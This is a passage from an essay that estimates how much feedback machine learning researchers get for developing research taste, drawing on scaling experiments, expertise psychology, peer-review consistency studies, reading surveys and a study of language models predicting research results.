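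Better tuning doesn't remove every limit. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The laws agreed near the data but diverged as they were extrapolated further, because their estimates of the irreducible error varied widely. The largest model in the final test was also small, with about 1/26 as many parameters as Moshi. And the method covers only changes to the model. If a project changes the training data, equal prediction error no longer implies equal ability, and predicting ability directly is unreliable too. In earlier work led by Lourie, as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. Small experiments therefore give much less guidance to researchers who work mainly on data.

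Choosing between pre-norm and post-norm still took judgement after 1,535 runs. If each design has its own irreducible error, the fitted curves put post-norm ahead at sizes larger than those tested. If both have the same irreducible error, pre-norm stays ahead. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune at every stage, did better at the sizes they tested, and stayed ahead when the irreducible error was assumed to be the same. These are sensible reasons, but the researchers already knew which design the field had settled on. Someone in 2018 with the same plots could have used the first set of curves to argue for post-norm.

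### The conditions for trustworthy intuition

Even when an experiment contains evidence about which projects to choose, the researcher still has to learn from it. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in other professions. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out to compare two opposed views of expert judgement. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuition, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose quick decisions were often good. They expected to disagree and mostly didn't. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up the answer from memory, and they give two conditions for it to develop:

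- The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between cues a person could identify and what happens next.
- The person must have enough opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. Stock pickers don't meet both conditions, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would help. Poker has high validity despite its uncertainty, because good bets pay off over many hands. A person's confidence is a poor guide to their skill, since a lucky run can make them feel skilled when they aren't. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions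 exists but develops only under identifiable conditions.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a similar distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, Hogarth (2002) explains that a kind environment gives people accurate and timely feedback. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can grow confident in wrong judgements. Hogarth's best-known example is a New York physician of the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. The physician felt each patient's tongue before predicting the disease, and his predictions always came true because his hands were spreading it.

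Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, define the distinction more exactly by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which they use what they have learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match or differ only by random noise, and wicked if they differ systematically, because some cases never reach the learner or because the cases have since changed. A larger sample may not help in a wicked environment, which is the general form of the objection to counting a thousand runs.

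Experiment-level taste meets these conditions fairly well. Two runs with the same settings usually give similar results, so there are cues to learn, and results arrive within days. Repeating runs averages out ordinary noise, though hidden bugs still make some of the feedback ambiguous. The conditions no longer hold when the researcher uses a small experiment to predict how a much larger model will perform, since Hogarth and colleagues class predictions beyond the range of past data as wicked. Testing only a few configurations also systematically makes a method look worse than it is, because the best of four can't beat the best possible one and usually falls well short. Rerunning the same four with new starting values doesn't correct this error and makes the researcher more confident in the wrong answer.

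The conditions for learning project-level taste are much worse, especially the feedback. The example researcher has only 21 full outcomes after ten years, and the credit problem makes many of them ambiguous. Chess masters, by comparison, learn an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about a decade. Some skills require far fewer examples, as when a child learns to tell dogs from cats, but most people would consider choosing a research problem harder than that.

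The examples are also unrepresentative, in several of the ways that Hogarth and colleagues describe. Researchers never see how the ideas they rejected would have turned out. Someone whose first project in an area goes badly may avoid the area and so never correct the bad impression, which psychologists call the hot stove effect. Fields also change, so a lesson about which problems were tractable with one processor may be out of date when everyone has a hundred. A laboratory leader who believes in a project gives it the best students and the most computing. The project then does well partly for that reason, and the leader's faith in it looks like foresight, much as the physician's diagnoses did.

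It is less clear whether there are valid cues for choosing projects. Kahneman and Klein discuss Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasters, in which experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They think the experts failed because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. If the fate of a research direction is equally unpredictable, no amount of feedback will teach anyone to choose well. A 1992 review by James Shanteau does list physicists and mathematicians among the professions with real expertise. But this is only weak evidence that researchers can learn to choose projects, because physicists can be expert at solving problems without being expert at choosing them.

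Kahneman and Klein call such a split fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Such professionals often get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, while feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They are prone to overconfidence because their real skill at the short-term tasks makes them feel competent at the others. A machine learning researcher who has been right about a series of experiments may be just as confident when choosing a research direction.

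Predicting whether a method will work closely resembles the analyst's task of predicting whether the company will do well. But whether the method is worth a year of work also depends on how many other groups have noticed the same opportunity, which researchers cannot learn from their own training runs.

### The case for transfer

Some experienced mentors reply that good judgement in research is a fairly general skill. People who get better at one part of it often get better at the others, because every part draws on the same knowledge of how things work. On this view, a researcher who learns from an experiment why post-norm networks are hard to train can use that explanation to predict trouble in deeper networks, recognize the same fault in an unrelated design, and turn down a project that depends on avoiding it. The explanation can also help the researcher judge projects nobody has tried,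 which have no outcomes to learn from.

Klein's fire commanders give this reply some support. They usually considered a single plan, imagined carrying it out to look for problems, and changed it if necessary. This depended on knowing how flames spread and how buildings fail, which they had learned from many smaller observations. Kahneman and Klein write that the commanders drew on imagined fires and years of conversation as well as real fires. But the firefighting decisions they learned from were much like the ones they later made. Their example therefore shows that causal knowledge helps within a task, but provides little evidence about whether knowledge gained from tuning networks helps researchers choose research directions.

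Small experiments may teach some of the skills needed to choose projects. Hogarth and colleagues point out that Edward Thorndike explained the transfer of skills in 1903 by the elements that two situations share. Choosing a project and running an experiment both require judgments such as whether a method will train stably, whether a gain will hold at a larger size, and how long a test will take. But choosing a project also requires judgments that experiments hardly involve, such as whether anyone needs the result.

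Small experiments can still help researchers choose projects if they teach them to judge feasibility. Suppose a project succeeds only if it is both feasible and important, and that half of the candidate projects are feasible, half are important, and the two are unrelated. Someone who picks at random succeeds 25% of the time. Someone who can always recognize a feasible project, but not an important one, succeeds 50% of the time. If other groups have already taken most of the good problems, so that only 10% of the feasible projects are important, the same skill raises the success rate from 5% to only 10%. In both cases, judging feasibility perfectly doubles the success rate but can't raise it any further.

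Researchers can also make the two kinds of decision more alike, for example by using Klein's premortem. Before a project begins, the team members imagine that it has failed badly and take two minutes to write down why. A small experiment could check many of these reasons, such as a gain that disappears after proper tuning. Running that experiment first gives the team quick feedback on part of the project choice and leaves fewer possible explanations if the project later fails.

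There is little direct evidence for the mentors' reply. The scaling study shows that small experiments can contain information about large ones, but it tested models, not the people who train them. Kahneman and Klein drew on evidence about nurses, firefighters and forecasters, not machine learning researchers. A proper test would train one group of researchers to predict the results of small experiments, leave another group untrained, and ask both to rank old project proposals whose outcomes the organizers know. If the trained group ranked them better, experimental answers would belong in the count for project-level taste. If it improved only at predicting experiments, most of the 290 would have to be removed from that count.

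## Counting critique from advisors, colleagues and reviewers

An advisor who doubts a project is directly judging the choice of project, so critique can teach project-level taste even if experiments teach researchers only how to run better experiments. Conferences publish good figures on the number of reviews, and surveys show roughly how much time students spend with their supervisors, but hardly anyone records informal conversations between colleagues.

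A remark counts as feedback on taste only if it concerns a choice about the research. For example, a colleague might warn that another group solved the problem two years ago, or a reviewer might complain that the experiment compares a carefully tuned new method with an untuned old one. A lot of critique isn't about taste. When a colleague points out a confusing paragraph or a bug, the paper or the code gets better, but the researcher learns nothing about whether the work was worth doing.

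### Time with a supervisor

The journal Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students worldwide, and about half said they spent less than one hour a week with their supervisor. The share was 61% in the United Kingdom and 60% in Germany, while in India 60% got at least an hour. Of the respondents in the United States, 273 spent less than one hour, 249 spent between one and three hours, and 43 spent more than three (Powell, 2025, *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape*). The median student there therefore got slightly more than an hour. If the three groups averaged half an hour, two hours and four hours, the overall mean was 1.4 hours.

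These figures are only a rough guide to machine learning. The respondents were self-selecting and came from across the sciences, according to Dementia Researcher's *Nature’s 2025 PhD survey*. Supervisors also spend much of their time with students on things other than critique. When Nature asked students worldwide for the best thing their supervisor had done, 23% of the answers described support, understanding or care, and 20% described advice or guidance.

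The survey measured hours, so the number of remarks per hour is a guess. If an hour of supervision contains two remarks on the student's choices, one hour a week for 50 weeks gives 100 remarks a year. Half an hour a week with one remark per hour gives 25, and two hours a week with three per hour gives 300.

### Reviews received and written

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which send each paper to several anonymous reviewers. The reviewers score and comment on the paper, and an area chair reads their reviews and recommends a decision. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for its 2026 meeting, or 3.9 reviews per submission (ICLR, 2026). This average counts all submissions because the reviews presumably covered many of the 5,042 that authors withdrew. Counting only the 13,763 that got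 a final decision would give 5.5 reviews each. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which draws on ICLR's public records, puts the ratio near four in every year since 2021.

The other large conferences have grown quickly too. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reports that submissions to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) rose by 38% to 21,575 between 2024 and 2025. The list of reviewers grew faster, by 50% to 20,518, but the number of area chairs rose by only 19%, so each area chair has more papers to handle.

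The number of papers each author submits is harder to find. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to its 2026 meeting. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors with four or more submissions to serve as reviewers unless they are exempt. Both figures describe unusually productive people, and neither is an average.

The central case therefore assumes one paper from each of the researcher's three projects a year. Many papers need more than one submission, since ICLR accepted only 27.4% of valid submissions for 2026. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 published at other venues. If the researcher submits each paper 1.5 times on average and gets four reviews each time, that makes 18 reviews a year. The low case is six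 reviews, from two papers submitted once with three reviews each. The high case is 40, from five papers submitted twice with four reviews each time.

Part of each review concerns the researcher's choices. In 2021, NeurIPS asked reviewers to evaluate a paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance. Originality and significance bear on whether the project was worth doing, while clarity is about the writing and quality is largely about the proofs and experiments. The low, central and high estimates are based on an assumed one, two and three remarks on choices per review, which gives 6, 36 and 120 such remarks a year.

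Researchers also write reviews. The 18,054 people who reviewed for ICLR in 2026 wrote an average of 4.2 reviews each. ICLR's fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers, which would lower the average to 3.5, but *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cautions against mixing the two counts. The load per conference has hardly changed since 2014, when most NeurIPS reviewers received four papers. Someone who reviews for two conferences a year writes about eight reviews. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) estimates that researchers in that neighbouring field write many more, 25 to 32 a year, although the few PhD students in the survey wrote fewer.

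A reviewer who reads the other reviews of a paper can see whether more experienced reviewers noticed a problem they missed. This is useful practice, but the paper is someone else's, so those reviews do not count as critique of the researcher's own choices.

### Yearly figures for critique

Critique from colleagues is the least documented of the three sources. The central estimate is one useful remark a week on a research choice, or 50 a year. The low estimate is ten a year, for someone who works mostly alone, and the high estimate is one every working day.

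| Items per year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks on choices, from advisors | 25 | 100 | 300 |
| Remarks on choices, from colleagues | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Remarks on choices, from reviewers | 6 | 36 | 120 |
| All remarks on choices | 41 | 186 | 670 |
| Remarks on writing and code | 82 | 372 | 1,340 |

Only the reviews per paper and the hours of supervision are based on measurements. The last row assumes two remarks on writing or code for every remark on a choice. For the years after the PhD, the advisor row covers a manager or senior collaborator, who may give more or less critique than an advisor.

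Over ten years, the central researcher hears 1,860 remarks on choices, compared with 290 answers from experiments and 30 project outcomes. Most of the remarks concern single experiments. If half of the reviewers' remarks and a tenth of everyone else's concern the choice of project, the researcher hears 33 remarks on project choice a year, or 330 in ten years, which is still 11 for each project outcome. These totals include repeats, and an advisor who raises the same doubt at five meetings tells the researcher much less the fifth time than the first.

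### What critique can do that an outcome cannot

Critique can arrive before the researcher has done the work. If a colleague points out in the first week that a project depends on data nobody can get, the researcher saves months and learns something about choosing projects. Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* reprints Preetum Nakkiran's suggestion that researchers write a few pages and ask for feedback before committing more than a month to a project. The pages explain why the question is interesting, why the answer will be valuable and what the researcher expects to find. Conference reviews come after the paper is written, but still much sooner than adoption by other researchers. In 2021, NeurIPS sent authors their first reviews about ten weeks after the submission deadline.

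Critics also give reasons, which the researcher can often check without trusting the critic. If a reviewer claims that an earlier paper contains the same idea, the researcher can read that paper to see whether the claim is right, regardless of the reviewer's judgement or fame. By contrast, the value of a score without reasons depends entirely on the reviewer's judgement.

Critique can also cover ideas that nobody tries. The example researcher has 300 ideas in ten years. At two minutes each, a mentor could rate them all in ten hours, or one hour a year. The researcher could then check whether the chosen ideas got higher ratings than the rejected ones. This works only if the mentor had no part in the choice, because if the researcher pursued the ideas the mentor liked, those ideas will have higher ratings regardless of how good the mentor's judgement is.

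### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who were in charge of selecting papers for NeurIPS, tested how much the decisions depended on who made them. They chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

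Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 with 882 papers and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They did not tell the reviewers that a second committee was judging the same paper. The committees reached different decisions on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have differed on 35.1%. A new committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Decisions had become no less consistent since the first experiment, although the conference had grown more than fivefold.

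The 23.0% rate slightly understates how often the committees disagreed. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Each of these counts as an agreement, although neither committee reached a decision on it. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs about papers on which the committees had split, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. Other splits arose because one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. For 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

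The two committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This makes it hard to learn from reviewers what an exceptional project looks like. Careless reviewing cannot be the whole explanation, because even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

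Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score reflects the paper and how much reflects the reviewer. They treated the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

*y*_*ij* = *f*_*i* + *b*_*j* + *ε*_*ij*

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b* is how generous the reviewer generally is, and *ε* is the reviewer's personal opinion of this particular paper. From about 6,000 scores, they estimated variances of 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *ε*. After they corrected for generosity, half of the remaining variation came from shared quality and half from personal opinion. A simulation with these numbers and three reviewers per paper predicted that a second committee would accept about 63% of the papers the first had accepted, but they observed only half. The gap could be chance, since each committee accepted only about 40 papers in the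 experiment, but the simulation also leaves out much of how committees decide.

### Whether reviewers can predict influence

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. For example, Cortes and Lawrence note that committees accepting papers by their number of references would make identical but worthless decisions. To test whether the real scores were informative, Cortes and Lawrence counted how many citations each 2014 submission had seven years later. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate.

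The correlation between score and citations was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognizing weak papers but poor at recognizing strong ones.

The result for accepted papers is weaker evidence against reviewers' judgment than it seems. The conference chose those papers mostly for their high scores, so the scores varied little, which weakens any correlation. Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence, and reviewers were mainly rating quality. Their answers to a question about whether a paper might have a major impact did predict the citations of accepted papers, though only weakly (a correlation of 0.16). Their confidence in their own scores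 predicted citations better (0.25), perhaps because clear papers make reviewers confident and also attract readers.

Later data from ICLR look more favourable. Among papers based on proofs, *Execution and Evaluation* found a rank correlation of 0.55 between review scores and citations from 2019 to 2023. But acceptance itself may explain some of that correlation, because papers at a famous conference get more readers. A researcher can therefore learn something from a very low score, but little from the difference between a good score and an excellent one.

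### Agreement about proposals

Reviewers judge finished papers, whereas taste is mostly needed before the work begins. The TASTE benchmark tests judgements at that earlier stage. Baig and colleagues built it from the scores that ten AI safety researchers gave to machine-written proposals. It has 92 pairs of proposals, and the estimated agreement among experienced researchers on these pairs is 77%.

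The 77% applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues had filtered in ways that raise agreement. They kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident in both judgements after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. To estimate agreement, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checked whether the same proposal scored higher. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. These figures are encouraging for clear cases, but the filter removed the close ones, which are usually where a student choosing between two projects needs help.

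Discussion did little to increase agreement overall. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement with outside researchers rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it, but among all preferences it went from 53% to 49%. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores hardly changed, from 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews to 0.586 at the end.

In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can settle these disagreements. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. An experiment might settle a disagreement about facts, but even complete results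 might not settle one about importance.

Baig and colleagues compared researchers with one another, not with the results of carrying out the proposals, so none of these percentages measures how accurately they judged outcomes. Ten people from two AI safety organizations could agree often because they share a mistaken view of what matters.

### The case for ignoring mentors

Christian Szegedy says that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected. If that is true of researchers in general, the 1,860 remarks in this count could do more harm than good. He reasons that a good idea must either be ahead of other people's or defy conventional wisdom, and that defying it takes less skill but more courage. Sergey Gorbunov adds that established researchers have their own agendas, and that graduate school is the only time when people can fail as often as they need to.

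Olah replied with a warning about survivorship bias and said that researchers mature at different times. Some PhD students would thrive on setting their own agenda, Olah said, but many would struggle.

Szegedy's experience is also compatible with useful criticism. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, ten of them good, and the mentors dismiss seven of the good ideas and 81 of the bad ones. The researcher could truthfully say that the mentors dismissed most of the good ideas. But three of the 12 ideas they liked were good, or 25%, compared with seven of the 88 they dismissed, or 8%. Trying only the ideas the mentors liked would raise the success rate from 10% to 25%, but the researcher would miss most of the good ideas.

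A researcher who can try only a few ideas and needs one of them to work should listen to mentors, but one who is aiming for a single exceptional result has more reason to ignore them, particularly if mentors judge unusual ideas worst. The NeurIPS results partly support Szegedy here, since the committees could not agree on the best papers and rejected one that became more influential than almost everything they accepted.

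### Machine-written reviews

Researchers can now have a language model write their reviews. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. Its retrospective does not give the number of flagged reviews and describes such detectors as far from perfect. Any estimate of how much review text models have changed also has to separate reviewers who use a model to polish their English from those who have it judge the paper. Powell reports that only 11% of doctoral students in the United States were comfortable using AI to conduct a peer review, but some of the others may use it anyway.

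ICLR (2025) responded by announcing that reviewers who post very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected without review. People write bad reviews too. Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, acknowledge that many authors have received late or low-quality reviews, and they link the difficulty of maintaining quality to the conference's growth.

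So far, the number of reviews per paper has not changed, and it is hard to tell whether their quality has. *Execution and Evaluation* found that ICLR reviews have become shorter since 2022 and that reviewers have become less confident. For papers based on proofs, the correlation between scores and citations fell from 0.55 to 0.38 in 2024 and 2025. Machine-written reviews could explain part of the fall. But the newer papers have had less time to be cited, and from 2025 ICLR required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer, which may have brought in less experienced people. The 2026 reviews are also hard to compare with earlier ones because, after a leak exposed reviewers' identities, ICLR stopped the discussion and reset every score to its value before the authors replied.

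A machine-written review can still point out a missing comparison or an error in a proof. It is less likely to help a researcher choose a project, since the models scored between about 41% and 60% on the TASTE pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Four reviewers who consult the same model may also give the author fewer than four independent opinions.

If half of all reviews became worthless for this reason, the central researcher would lose 18 of 186 remarks a year, or about 10%. The proportional loss would be larger for project-level taste. Remarks on the choice of project would fall from 33 a year to 24, because reviewers supply more than half of them. The researcher would then depend more on advisors and colleagues, who know the work better but are more likely to share the researcher's mistakes.

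## Counting what is learned from other people's projects

An advisor and colleagues who share a researcher's mistakes are unlikely to correct them, but the results of other people's projects might, and many of those results are public. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), which describes a tool for finding promising papers, counts 148,150 new papers in the thirteen months from October 2025 to October 2026, using a broad definition of AI. Nobody can follow more than a tiny share of these, so a count of what researchers learn from them has to start from what people read.

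### How much researchers read

The best figures on article reading come from a series of surveys that began in 1977. *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (Tenopir, Christian and Kaufman, 2019) analysed 606 responses from many countries to the 2018 survey. On average, respondents had read 19.9 articles in the past month, and the 63 computer scientists averaged 16.8. Reading meant going beyond the title and abstract into the body. When asked about the last article they had read, 67% said they were reading it for the first time. At these rates, a computer scientist does 202 readings a year, of which 136 are first readings.

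A few heavy readers raise the average. Half of all respondents had read ten articles or fewer, which gives about 81 new papers a year. People who read little may also have ignored the survey, which would make both figures too high. But computer scientists rated conference proceedings as more important than any other group did, and some of them may have counted only journal articles, which would make their totals too low.

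Researchers do not seem to read more as more papers appear. Tenopir, King and colleagues (2015) surveyed staff at five American universities in 2012 for *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use*. Respondents reported reading an average of 20.7 articles a month, close to the 2018 figure. The researchers suggested that academics might be reaching a limit on how much they can read.

Two groups of computer scientists have published figures on their own reading. *PST-Bench* (2024) prints the rules of a reading group that required each student to read two papers a week (about 100 a year) and share notes, or pay a small fine to those who did. *Community-Driven Comprehensive Scientific Paper Summarization* (2022) describes a computer vision group whose members wrote summaries for one another and each read at most 65 papers in a year. Members of both groups presumably read other papers too, so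 their totals were probably higher, but these figures suggest that a typical researcher reads around 100 papers a year rather than 1,000.

Most of this reading is fairly careful. In the 2018 survey, 35% of computer scientists said they had read all of their last article with great care, and another 33% said they had read parts of it that way. If the 35% applies to new papers, the researcher reads 48 a year in full with great care.

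Skimming is much harder to measure. *WisPaper* (2025), which presents a search tool for researchers, reports that 50 to 100 new papers appear each day in a single subject category, and that the tool narrows these to three to five that match the user's interests. Someone who looked at the abstract and main figure of each match on 250 working days would skim 750 to 1,250 papers a year. This estimate is based on what the tool delivers, so we can only guess how much people skim without it.

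### Talks, meetings and projects followed from the start

Researchers often hear about a result before they read the paper, and a result learned both ways should count only once. In the 2012 survey, 74% of respondents already knew the information in the last article they had read. Of these, 20% had first heard it from a colleague, in conversation or by email, and 6.5% at a conference or workshop. In engineering, technology and mathematics, these sources together accounted for 42%, though only 45 people in those fields answered.

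No comparable survey covers how many talks machine learning researchers attend. One a week, or about 50 a year, is a reasonable guess for someone at a university or a large laboratory. The low guess is ten a year, mostly at one conference, and the high guess is 100.

Researchers can follow some of other people's projects from the first proposal to the final result, usually because they work in the same group. Suppose the example researcher has five close colleagues who each run three projects a year, for a total of 15. If the researcher is a co-author on a third of them, the other ten count as other people's projects. The low estimate is two projects a year, for someone who keeps up with a friend's work, and the high estimate is 30, for someone in a group with ten other active members.

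Even the central estimate is 100 projects in ten years, more than three times the researcher's own 30. The researcher learns far more from a colleague's project than from a paper. They hear why the colleague expected the idea to work, see which early results worried the group, and, if the colleague gave up, find out what happened. People describe their own projects selectively, even at group meetings, but they can't easily hide an abandoned project from someone who sits nearby.

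### When somebody else's result is feedback

A published result tests a reader's judgement mainly when the reader formed an opinion of the project before seeing the result. Otherwise, the result tends to seem obvious afterwards, and the reader cannot tell whether they would have chosen the project. A reader who expected the method to fail and then sees it work learns that at least one of their reasons was wrong.

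The clearest case is a paper that tests an idea the reader once had. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah calls this a chance to get "precious feedback for free". The example researcher has 270 untried ideas after ten years. If other groups published tests of one in five, the researcher would see 54 outcomes, nearly twice as many as from their own projects. These outcomes would also be for ideas the researcher passed over, which their own projects give no information about.

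A reader can create more of these cases by covering the results. They read the question and the method, write down which method they expect to perform best and why, and then look at the tables. At nine minutes a paper, doing this for 136 papers a year would take about 21 hours. Few researchers appear to do it regularly.

The 2012 survey gives some idea of how often ordinary reading affects a researcher's choices. Respondents said that 6.1% of their last readings had made them question their work, and that 23.7% had narrowed, broadened or changed its focus. Questioning one's work is closer to the definition of feedback, because a paper can change someone's focus just by introducing a new topic. In engineering, technology and mathematics, two of 66 respondents (3.0%) said the article had made them question their work.

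The table applies these percentages to new papers and talks, using 3.0% in the low case, 6.1% in the central case and 23.7% in the high case. It counts each project followed from the start as one item of feedback. It leaves out skimmed papers, although a few of them would qualify.

| Items per year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers skimmed | 250 | 750 | 1,250 |
| New papers read beyond the abstract | 81 | 136 | 250 |
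| Of these, read closely throughout | 29 | 48 | 88 |
| Talks heard | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Feedback from papers and talks | 3 | 11 | 83 |
| Feedback from projects followed from the start | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| All feedback from other people's projects | 5 | 21 | 113 |

The central figure for new papers comes from the average computer scientist, and the low figure from the median respondent in 2018. The high figure is an assumption of one paper per working day. In the central estimate, a researcher gets 210 items of feedback from other people's projects over ten years, or seven for each project of their own. This is small compared with the 1,360 papers they read in that time, and it depends heavily on the 6.1%, which comes from academics in all fields who each described a single article. A researcher who habitually predicted results could get several times as much feedback from the same reading.

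### Failures that nobody publishes

Published papers are a misleading sample of the projects researchers try, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, analysed the same problem in business. Managers study the firms around them to see what works, but the firms that failed have mostly disappeared. Denrell showed that a risky practice can look beneficial even if it lowers average performance, because observers see the firms that took the risk and succeeded but miss those that failed.

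The same thing can happen to someone who learns about research from papers. Suppose 100 groups try cautious projects and 100 try bold ones. Every cautious project produces a result worth 4 points on some scale of value. Of the bold projects, 20 produce a result worth 10 points, and 80 produce no result and no paper.

| | Cautious projects | Bold projects |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that tried | 100 | 100 |
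| Papers published | 100 | 20 |
| Average value of a published project | 4 | 10 |
| Average value of all projects | 4 | 2 |

Someone who reads the literature would conclude that bold projects are two and a half times as valuable as cautious ones, when on average they are worth half as much. Reading more papers would make them more confident in the wrong conclusion. Bold projects could still be the better choice if a few successes were worth 100 points instead of 10, but readers can't tell from published papers alone how many projects failed for each one that succeeded.

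Unpublished failures also distort the feedback researchers get on their own untried ideas. Take the researcher whose chosen ideas succeed 40% of the time and whose 270 rejected ideas would have succeeded only 10% of the time. Other groups try 90 of the rejected ideas, so nine succeed and 81 fail. If those groups publish eight of the successes and eight of the failures, the researcher reads 16 papers and finds that half of the ideas worked. They would conclude that the ideas they rejected were better than the ones they kept, even though their judgement was good. They could correct for this if they knew what share of failures get published, but hardly anyone knows that.

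Papers do contain some failures. A typical machine learning paper compares a new method with several older ones, and all but one of the methods lose. But the winner is usually the authors' own method, which they had every reason to tune well, so readers may learn mainly that new methods win.

Projects followed from the start are much less affected, since the researcher knew about them before anyone knew the outcome. Following a hundred of them over ten years can give a rough idea of how often a certain kind of project fails. Conversation also helps, because a colleague at another laboratory might mention having tried an idea for two months without success, and that failure may never appear in the literature.

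### Watching compared with doing

Even a complete record might teach less than experience. One argument for this, which some people apply to language models as well as humans, is that feedback improves the abilities a learner was using when it arrived. Someone who picks a question and designs the experiment uses their judgement at each step, and the result can correct that judgement. Carrying out a project that an advisor designed uses other skills, so those are the ones that improve. A reader who never had to choose between the ideas in a paper would learn even less about how to choose.

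Supporters of this argument often mention an experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten in each pair walked around a chamber while the other rode in a gondola that moved with the first, so both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement. The kitten that rode did not put out its paws when someone lowered it towards a surface, and it did not avoid a visible drop.

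The comparison with research is loose, because the passive kitten could not learn how its own movements changed what it saw, while a reader has usually run plenty of experiments. Guiding a paw also has little in common with judging a proposal. Studies of students are somewhat closer. Students remember more when they test themselves than when they reread, and Manu Kapur found that those who struggled with a problem before their teacher explained it did better on later problems of a different kind. Both groups had to produce their own answers, as a reader does when predicting a result. These findings support discounting passive reading, but they give less reason to discount a paper whose result the reader tried to predict.

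There is also direct evidence that professionals learn from other people's work. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, used ten years of data on 71 heart surgeons who performed more than 6,500 operations with a new technology. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from other surgeons' failures than from their successes. Drawing on psychology, KC and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to blame their own failures on circumstances, which leaves them with little to correct, but to look for a cause when somebody else fails.

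If researchers are like the surgeons in this respect, they would learn most from observing other people's failures, which journals and conferences mostly leave out. The ten or so projects a year that a researcher can follow from the inside are therefore more valuable. But the surgeons were performing the same operation themselves, so the study shows that watching can add to practice but doesn't settle whether it could replace it. Surgeons also find out much sooner than researchers whether their work went well.

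### Predicting results from published papers

How much a person could learn from the public record depends on how much it contains. One way to measure this is to train a language model on past papers and test whether it can predict the results of new ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, did this with pairs of competing methods. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper. The researchers had a language model describe each method without its results, then asked the trained model which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answer was the method that won on more of them. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

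They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each including at least one method published after the model's training data ended. The trained model, which could also search older papers, chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before training. Training on the labels alone improved accuracy, but training on explanations the model had written itself did not. An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, improved only from 45% to 54% with the same 6,000 pairs, perhaps because it started with less knowledge of recent research.

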